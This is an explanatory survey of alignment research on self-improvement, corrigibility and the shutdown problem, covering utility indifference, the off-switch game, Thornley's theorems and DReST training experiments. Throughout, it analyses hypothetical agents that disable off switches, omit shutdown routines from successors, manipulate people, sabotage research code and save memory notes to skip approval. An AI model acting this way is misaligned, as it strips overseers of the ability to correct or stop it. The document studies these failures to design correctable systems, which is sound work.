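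An agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still do so when it is indifferent, so the result does not prove that the agent will leave a limit in place.

Laboratories test new language models rather than asking today's models to prove that their successors are safe. Tests can give high confidence but not certainty, and small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each new version has a 99% chance of keeping a particular limit, whatever happened in earlier generations. After 50 versions, the chance that the limit has survived every change is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 99.9% chance each time, it is about 95%. People can improve these odds by checking for the limit after each change and restoring it if it is missing, provided that the latest version does not interfere with the check.

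### Would an AI want a better successor?

Omohundro expected agents to preserve their goals and to improve themselves, but these aims can conflict when an agent cannot be sure that its successor will share its goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems capable of self-improvement would have good reasons to avoid it.

Salib, a law professor, accepts the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. That argument combines orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the claim that it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends. He applies it to an AI that is about to build a more capable one. The builder faces its own alignment problem, because the new system may pursue different goals and may treat the old one as an obstacle or a source of spare computing power.

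Salib gives two reasons why an AI may not have an advantage over human developers even if it can give its successor an exact copy of the objective used in its own training. The first is that the objective may refer to the system itself. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips that *it* makes, a copy gets credit only for the copy's paper clips, and the two compete for the same steel. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for whatever happens in the world.

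The second reason is that systems often learn a goal that differs from the training objective, as the CoinRun agent did. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the original objective, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting. This would be progress by the official objective, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it values bending. To pass on its real goal, it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters, a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

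Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: seeing the risk, improving themselves, and aligning a successor. He expects them to come in that order because most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Self-improvement would then pause at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way", while the systems worked on alignment. If alignment came before self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without hesitation, but Salib points out that this would mean alignment was easier than expected, which would be good for people too.

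How strongly a system should hesitate to build a successor depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose the research assistant expects a speedup of 4.6 from its own work. A successor that shared its goal would achieve 10, while one with a different goal would neglect the code and leave the speedup at 1. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares the goal, then building it is worth 10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*. This is more than 4.6 only if *p* is above 40%, so an assistant with little confidence in its alignment methods would refuse. But if staff were going to retire the assistant tomorrow, before its own work produced any speedup, not building the successor would be worth only 1, and any chance that the successor would share its goal would make building it the better choice. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and he sees this as a further reason for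 AIs to hold back progress. If they can't hold it back, the prospect of being retired is instead a reason to risk building a successor that may not share their goals.

One objection to Salib's argument is that copies may share the original's goals. An assistant that wants the training code to be fast, no matter who speeds it up, has no reason to fear a copy with the same goal. The argument is also weaker for modest changes. If the assistant edits its scaffold but not its parameters, the tendencies produced by training remain, although the new instructions may direct them differently. Salib considers faster hardware relatively low-risk, but notes that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. An AI that was cautious about full retraining could therefore still accept a good deal of self-improvement.

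Competition is another difficulty, because an AI that refuses to improve itself may lose to one that takes the risk. Developers who worry about AI keep building it for similar reasons. Salib replies that AI systems may be better than people at keeping agreements, because they could show each other their code and there would be only a few of them at first. He adds that they might cooperate to stop people from building better AI, for example by putting bugs in research code or damaging hardware. That would slow self-improvement, but it would hardly be a limit imposed by people, since a laboratory whose AI secretly sabotages its successor has lost control of that AI.

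An AI may also fail to see the risk, or see it and not care. Salib's argument is about systems that understand their own goals and plan to achieve them. He concedes in a footnote that people could use narrower systems that lack this understanding to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. This exception has become more important since 2024. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. By 2026, Claude models were writing most of Anthropic's code and speeding up training programs many times over. These systems were doing work people had assigned, so this doesn't refute the claim that an AI pursuing its own goals would hesitate. But it shows that self-improvement can advance a long way without depending on what the AI would choose.

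### Stepping back to reconsider

Language models have no explicit utility function and do not search for proofs, so it is not obvious that reflective stability matters for them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes how the skills that long tasks require could make it matter.

They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its immediate step at the bottom. The research assistant's stack might be "help the laboratory within its rules", then "speed up the training code", then "rewrite the data loader", then "fix this failing test". If the test keeps failing, a good researcher asks whether the data loader was worth rewriting, and an assistant that never asked such questions would waste days on bad ideas.

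Lucassen and colleagues propose that the agent should step back when replanning from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back sooner, it only works out the same plan again, and if it waits longer, it wastes time on a plan it would abandon if it reconsidered. Real systems would follow this rule only roughly, because replanning from every level at every step would be slow, but Lucassen and colleagues expect more capable systems to follow it more closely.

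An assistant that reconsiders its plans can also reconsider its highest-level rules. Suppose it follows the approval rule only because it has never examined the rule, and would reject it if it did. As the assistant gets better at noticing when a fresh look would change its next action, it becomes more likely to re-examine the approval rule too. It could then suddenly drop the rule after behaving well for a long time, because its planning had improved. This requires an assistant that is good at stepping back to reconsider and has a limit or preference it would change on reflection.

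Lucassen and colleagues looked for both conditions in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4. To study stepping back, they gave each model quadratic equations and told it to start by factoring, although none of the equations could be factored in the usual way. The model had to notice this and switch to the quadratic formula. They also interrupted the model's reasoning at intervals and asked whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo did not show this pattern.

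A second test gave less clear results. The models repeatedly chose among three gambling machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150, and had to learn from the payouts which machine was best. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the versions of GPT-4 showed no consistent order, and none of the models reliably settled on the best machine.

Lucassen and colleagues studied preferences using the card game *Dominion*. They asked each model which card it preferred in every pair from a set of six, and looked for cycles of the kind that allow a money pump. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When they pointed out a cycle and asked the model whether it wanted to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept the cycle.

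Lucassen and colleagues take the results as a sign that both conditions become more common as models improve, but they call the results very preliminary and say the fall in cycles is hard to interpret. Better models could be settling into consistent preferences that include cooperating with people, or they could be removing inconsistencies on which their cooperation depends, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A cycle among cards is also a plain mistake for anyone trying to win the game, so a model's willingness to fix one is weak evidence of whether it would drop a rule that it has no such reason to reject. The findings also varied with the wording of the questions, and both models were several generations old by late 2026.

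Reflection doesn't have to weaken a limit. An assistant that reconsiders the approval rule may conclude that staff know things it doesn't, or that it cares about staff being in charge, and then keep the rule for better reasons. The rule is most at risk when it conflicts with everything else the assistant is trying to do, as it did for the assistant that cared only about speed.

A new conclusion also has to be stored somewhere to last. A language model with fixed parameters may conclude during one task that it need not follow the approval rule, then start the next task with the rule intact. But if it can write to its own memory, it may save a note that small experiments don't need approval, and later runs will start from that note. If the laboratory trains a successor on records of the assistant's work, the successor may learn to skip approval without ever considering whether it is needed.

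## Corrigibility and why it is hard to specify

An approval rule lets staff catch mistakes in what the research assistant does. Staff may also need to correct the assistant itself, for example because they gave it the wrong goal. A corrigible agent would cooperate with this correction, but an agent that judges every change by its present goal has a reason to resist it, even if it understands that staff intended a different goal.

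### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual reasons for a rational agent to resist. They set four minimum requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
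- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. It may create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

A corrigible research assistant would shut down when staff pressed the off switch. It would not describe a risky rewrite as routine to keep staff from pressing the switch. If the program that listens for the switch crashed overnight, the assistant would restart it or leave a message. It would also build the shutdown routine into its helper programs and its successor.

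Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, adds that a corrigible agent does not hide its thought processes from its programmers. Its entry also allows a different approach to successors, in which the agent has no preference for modifying itself or building other agents.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has a motive to resist correction. They argue that penalising each kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving staff or blocking the switch, leaves that motive in place. If the assistant wants speed and staff are thinking of changing its goal, it gains by convincing them that the goal is already right. A penalty for deception then gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They write that if a toaster design burns bread, nobody should add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

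To make the problem precise, they study a small part of it, the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The task is to find a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
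4. It gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a shorter version. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility, which also covers repairs, changes to the agent's design, and successors. The competence requirement matters because a machine that does nothing would satisfy the other two.

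The ban on an agent causing its own shutdown exists because an agent that wanted to be switched off might misbehave on purpose to make people do it. Thorstad drops the ban, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it.

### Obedience, passivity and good values

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A submissive research assistant would delete the laboratory's data if an intruder told it to.

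An agent can obey every instruction and still not be corrigible if it influences which instructions it gets. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent's reward for each petrol car is 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Its reward for each electric car is always 1. The agent switches to electric cars as soon as the button is pressed. But it can also build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby the public to press the button later, and it does so whenever lobbying has any effect.

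*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates three conditions that together make shutdown useful to people. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it.

- **Obedience.** When the user asks it to shut down, the chatbot and anything it has created shut down. It doesn't open a new chat window and carry on.
- **Vigilance.** The user asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better for them than continuing. A chatbot that manipulates the user into staying can break this condition.
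- **Caution.** On average, shutting the chatbot down would leave the user no worse off than some neutral level. Otherwise it could make itself indispensable, and the user would have no good reason to stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions leaves the user at or above the neutral level on average. When continuing is worse than stopping, the user asks the system to stop, and it does. When the system continues, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is no worse than neutral on average.

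Unlike the ban on *trying* to manipulate people, their definition concerns behaviour rather than intentions. This makes it easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the system, but it misses some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A well-informed person might still prefer not to stop the agent.

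Passivity can conflict with corrigibility. If the program that monitors the off switch crashes, a passive assistant does nothing because nobody has asked it to help, while a corrigible one repairs the program or reports the fault. An oracle that answers questions only when asked is passive, but it isn't corrigible if it lies about its defects.

Corrigibility is also different from having good values. An agent with good values might refuse to shut down if it was sure that stopping would do harm, whereas a corrigible agent would shut down anyway. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent can meet the shutdown conditions for corrigibility and still harm people on average, or violate them and still benefit people on average. The case for corrigibility is that developers may be wrong about an agent's values, and they can fix the error only if the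 agent lets them.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Suppose the research assistant gets a utility of 100 from finishing its run and 0 from being shut down. It expects staff to press the switch half the time, and disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 1 = 99, so it disables the switch.

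The laboratory could add a reward for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. With a reward of 60, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, still less than 99. With a reward of 150, the assistant would rather be switched off than finish. If it couldn't reach the switch itself, it might do something alarming so that staff would press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. A reward of 100 works here, but only until circumstances change. If faster hardware made finishing worth 200, for example, a reward of 100 would be too small.

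Utility indifference, a technique devised by Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. Let *N* be the normal utility function, *S* a utility function that favours shutting down, and *a* the agent's first action. The combined utility function is:

- *U* = *N* if nobody presses the button
- *U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

The payment *f*(*a*) is the expected value of *N* if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of *S* if somebody does, given action *a* in both cases:

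*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed; *a*] − E[*S* | pressed; *a*]

In the example, this is 100 − 0 = 100. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, and disabling it is worth 99. So the assistant has no reason to give up even a little value to stop staff from pressing the switch or to get them to press it.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that an AI wants to preserve even when it can modify itself. This version of the technique doesn't achieve that. Suppose the assistant is building its successor, and including the shutdown routine reduces the utility of finishing the task from 100 to 99. The technique sets the utility of shutdown equal to that of finishing, so the assistant gets 99 with the routine and 100 without it, whether or not shutdown occurs. It therefore leaves the routine out.

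A penalty in the shutdown function doesn't help. If *S* gives −1,000 when a successor ignores the switch, the compensating term for leaving out the routine rises to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so the total is still −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept any loss to its normal goal, however small, to avoid such a penalty, however large. In their example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't spend even a moment making the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

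This happens because, until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever will, and so has no use for a shutdown routine. Requiring it to pursue its normal goal until then therefore conflicts with requiring it to build obedient successors. Designers have to decide how much the agent should give up to pass the routine on. Setting no limit is a bad choice, because the agent might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could be shut down.

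Indifference may not protect the existing switch either. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that an agent might find another use for the switch's physical or computing resources. If removing the program that listens for the switch frees processor time worth 1, then removing it is worth 101 and leaving it alone is worth 100, so the assistant removes it even though it is indifferent to being shut down.

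Another fault appears when the agent can make the button press depend on chance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss will give an agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of *N* when the button is unpressed is 10. The utility added to compensate for shutdown makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would switch it off.

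Even the meaning of "shut down" can be unclear. If an agent is controlling a crane, cutting its power may endanger people nearby, but letting it finish safely means leaving part of it running. The laboratory would face a milder version of this problem if it shut down its assistant halfway through moving data.

These failures are specific to one formula and don't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Holtman and Nayebi have since proposed designs and proved that, under stated assumptions, the designs meet all five conditions. But Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet the conditions in every environment where the agent can, among other things, replace its future rewards with a very high constant. Holtman notes that an agent can meet all five conditions and still be less corrigible than people would like. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described building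 an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the press of a button as information, whereas utility indifference treats it as an event to compensate for. The robot's goal in the game is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

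Suppose the assistant is considering a new format for the laboratory's data. It assigns a 70% probability to the change being worth 10 to staff and 30% to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If staff never make mistakes, they will allow the change only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The assistant therefore keeps the switch working, because staff can use it to block a change that is bad by the assistant's own objective.

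Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the person's choice being informative. If staff pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 4 from acting directly, so the assistant would bypass them.

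If staff make the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.3 this equals 4, the value of acting without deferring, so the system no longer has a motive to defer. Sometimes a system should not have that motive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

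With these payoffs, the assistant defers only if staff are less likely to be wrong than it is. If a later version were 99% sure that the change was good, it would have no reason to defer to staff who erred at least 1% of the time. An agent therefore has less reason to keep its switch as it learns more about people's preferences, even if those people remain just as reliable. This is harmless if its growing confidence is justified, but staff may want a switch for cases where it isn't.

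Designers could make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would do its job less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this loss grows with the number of actions available to the agent. They also warn that their result assumes the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If there were another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

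Later papers analyse variants of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is not fully rational.

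*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot and a person who may know different things, and finds that the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, staff may see an alarm that usually means serious trouble, while an AI assistant has read a log showing that this alarm is false. Staff would be reasonable to stop the run, and the assistant would be reasonable, given its aim, to prevent them. Allowing limited communication between the two can make the robot defer even less often.

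### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure what the person values, but its beliefs about the possible answers are correct. Carey shows what can happen when those beliefs are wrong. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The AI system tries to infer the right value from the person's instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

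The faulty system believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the 1 it would get from the safe action or the 0 from shutting down. An order to shut down might help it decide between the two values, but it will take the risky action in either case. In 5% of all cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The person can never gain more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

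Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent instead studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

One remedy is to build in a shutdown command that the system must obey. In Carey's example, the person asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system does something else. A correct system yields a value of 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty system can act in a way that keeps the command from ever applying. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is small enough for people to verify. The system should have no reason to remove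 the module and at least a small reason to keep it, even if its programmers have made large errors elsewhere.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two objections that apply even if the programmers make no such error. The first is that an agent may not value learning. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misleading. Following the standard rule exactly can also take too much computation, so a realistic agent should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly.

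The second objection is that the agent may misread people. Suppose Rob, a personal assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that every value between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and it is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, perhaps because she misheard the question or is unsure what she wants, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e*. This is below 40 once *e* is more than about 1.2%, and Rob would then book without waiting for permission.

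Rob may still be glad to hear her answer, but Rob can learn from it and book the hotel anyway. Deferring would mean doing what she says.

Neth accepts that it may be right for an agent to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, but only if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. The stakes are higher when an action is irreversible, because a single failure to defer could do permanent harm, as in Neth's example of a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange.

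These objections show that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, but it can still be useful, since an agent that is unsure what people want often has a reason to ask.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game starts from a particular goal, helping a person. Thornley asks what follows from more general conditions on an agent's preferences. In his basic setting, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else about what happens afterwards. He proves three theorems:

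1. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses the button, it will try to cause the press.
2. If the agent has no preference between two prospects, anything it prefers to one of them it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.
3. A patient agent will sometimes give up part of its goal now to prevent or cause a press later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

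The theorems rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
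| Backward induction | It predicts what would follow each action, at least one step ahead, and chooses accordingly | 1 |
| Better chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B | 1 |
| Indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button | 1 |
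| Pareto indifference | Two histories are equally good if it achieves as much at every step and the button press, if any, comes at the same step | 3 |
| Patience | In the cases considered, it will accept less now for enough more later | 3 |

The second theorem, though about preferences in general, has a consequence for shutdown. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it has no preference between three facts in a short life and three in a long one, then by the theorem it must prefer four facts in a long life to three in a short one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. In the rest, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed, and by the first theorem it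 will act on that reason when it can.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent may interfere with a shutdown button even when doing so takes time and resources, as it usually does in practice. Suppose the agent prefers finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, and regards being shut down tomorrow as no different from finding nothing tomorrow. It would then rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and be shut down, so it will prevent the shutdown even if that takes all of today's effort. A less patient agent would be easier to shut down but also less useful.

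The theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of their assumptions. They don't prove that every useful agent will resist, so designers can look for an assumption that is safe to give up. Utility indifference breaks option set independence, but it has the problems already described. Thornley has explored designs that give up completeness.

Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. Developers could penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it could also interfere by hiding its behaviour, making threats, building a decoy button or copying itself. Training might make the agent averse to a few specific kinds of interference but not to interference in general. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the stakes are high.

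### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the moment when somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but prefers to drop it once told to. Likewise, an agent can prefer to keep running until somebody objects, and then prefer to stop.

One reason is that a request to stop is evidence of harm. Suppose the assistant's run is worth 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is damaging the laboratory's data. The assistant assigns a 2% probability to damage, so continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Staff ask it to stop in 90% of cases with damage and 5% of cases without. After a request, the probability of damage is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. Continuing is now worth about −20, so the assistant prefers to stop. This is compatible with all of Thornley's assumptions,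 because the assistant's preference about the outcome has changed.

A request also gives an agent that respects people's wishes a reason not to interfere with the switch. Without a request, the agent might not care whether it had tampered, but after one, tampering would mean defying somebody. The assumption that the agent is indifferent to attempted manipulation then fails. Thorstad adds that developers need to train a special aversion to tampering only if the agent doesn't already care enough about what people want.

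This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorems to show that useful agents will ignore requests, but it is less reassuring about very confident agents. If the assistant had begun with a 0.1% chance of damage, a request would raise it to only about 1.8%, and continuing would still be worth about 8. The assistant would carry on unless it also cared about the request itself. The agent's initial beliefs matter here, as they do in Neth's objection.

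An assistant that expects staff to press its off switch on Friday could disable the switch on Monday, before anyone has made a request. It has a reason to leave the switch alone if it values the information it would get from Friday's request, but this is the same argument as in the off-switch game and fails under the same conditions.

Many requests to stop also have nothing to do with harm. Staff might ask the assistant to stop a run because they need the computers for something else. If the assistant knows this, the request gives it no reason to think its work is harmful, so it will stop only if it cares enough about doing what they ask.

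## Designs for systems that accept correction

An agent that doesn't care what people want might still let them shut it down if it had no preference about when shutdown comes. Designers could also score an agent so that avoiding shutdown gains it nothing, rank obedience above its task, or make shutdown or correction its only goal. Most of these designs are supported by a proof or an experiment, but usually for a single agent, and getting the agent's successors to behave the same way is harder.

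### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they shut down at the same time. Such a research assistant would prefer a sixfold speedup to a threefold one if both runs ended at noon, but would have no preference between a threefold speedup in a run ending at noon and a sixfold speedup in one ending at midnight. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, so the theorems in the previous section that assume completeness don't apply to it.

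Here, an agent prefers one future to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In practice, an agent can rarely choose its shutdown time and can only change the odds. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It never accepts worse results at every shutdown time to change when it shuts down.

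Suppose an AI is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case the summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case it would score 9. The AI could write a script that raises the chance of late shutdown to 75%, but the effort would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes it. A neutral agent compares the scores separately for each shutdown time, and does not write the script because it lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown is early and from 9 to 7 if it is late.

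Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards this behaviour with a reward called DReST, which penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. The agent does the same task over and over. In round *i* its reward is:

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *n* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in three of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, a perfect score earns 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 with the long length and 0.9^(1 − 2) ≈ 1.11 with the short one. The rounds look identical to the agent, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time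 and scoring as well as it can.

Thornley et al. had already shown in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that the reward works for very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. The agents collect coins until they shut down, and can choose a longer run by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same run length) to 1 (choosing each length half the time), agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score 0.75. The DReST agents also collected more of what was available in the time they had chosen, 74% against 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents, perhaps because randomness kept them from relying too much on routes learned in training.

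In October 2026, an update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced the earlier language-model results, which had partly depended on the order of the answer options. In the new experiments, four open models trained on 2,048 questions about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. They learned to vary the shutdown time while almost always delivering the better work. They then answered questions unlike those in training, such as the one about the legal summary. The table shows how often they gave something up to influence shutdown, including on a follow-up test where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

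| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training clearly did more than make the answers noisier. Noise alone would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below that on the follow-up test, and all four still chose to influence shutdown about 95% of the time or more when doing so improved their score for a given length. However, on the main test every model accepted a lower score to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of its answers or more, which a neutral agent would never do. The questions were also hypothetical, so the models had no running task to lose.

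### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that such an agent has a high "safety tax", meaning that it gives up a lot of performance for safety. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, enough time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the short one still offered 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would get 100. The neutral agent would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because they compare its result only with the best possible result for the game length it chose.

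Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you are better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it more time.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The hope is that this problem will mostly disappear once the agents are in use. Companies would train agents on tasks where they can choose with certainty how long they run before shutdown, then use them on tasks where they can't. An agent that is unsure when it will shut down cannot pick a length at random, and it tries to do well at every possible length.

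Some of the loss would remain. Suppose the assistant loses its computers at noon, which counts as shutdown, unless it spends ten minutes renewing its reservation. Renewing would leave it with slightly worse code at every length, so it wouldn't renew, even if staff wanted it to finish. Staff could renew the reservation themselves, or give the assistant enough credit for renewing to improve its results at every length. They would have to notice each such case, but the loss would be much smaller than in the coin game.

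Successors are a more serious difficulty. A reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that these preferences alone don't guarantee obedient successors, because an agent will create other agents whenever doing so looks good enough for every possible shutdown time. Suppose a successor that ignores its own off switch would give a speedup of 8 instead of 6 if the assistant shuts down at noon, and 10 instead of 8 if it shuts down at midnight. The assistant would prefer to build that successor, even though it is neutral about its own shutdown.

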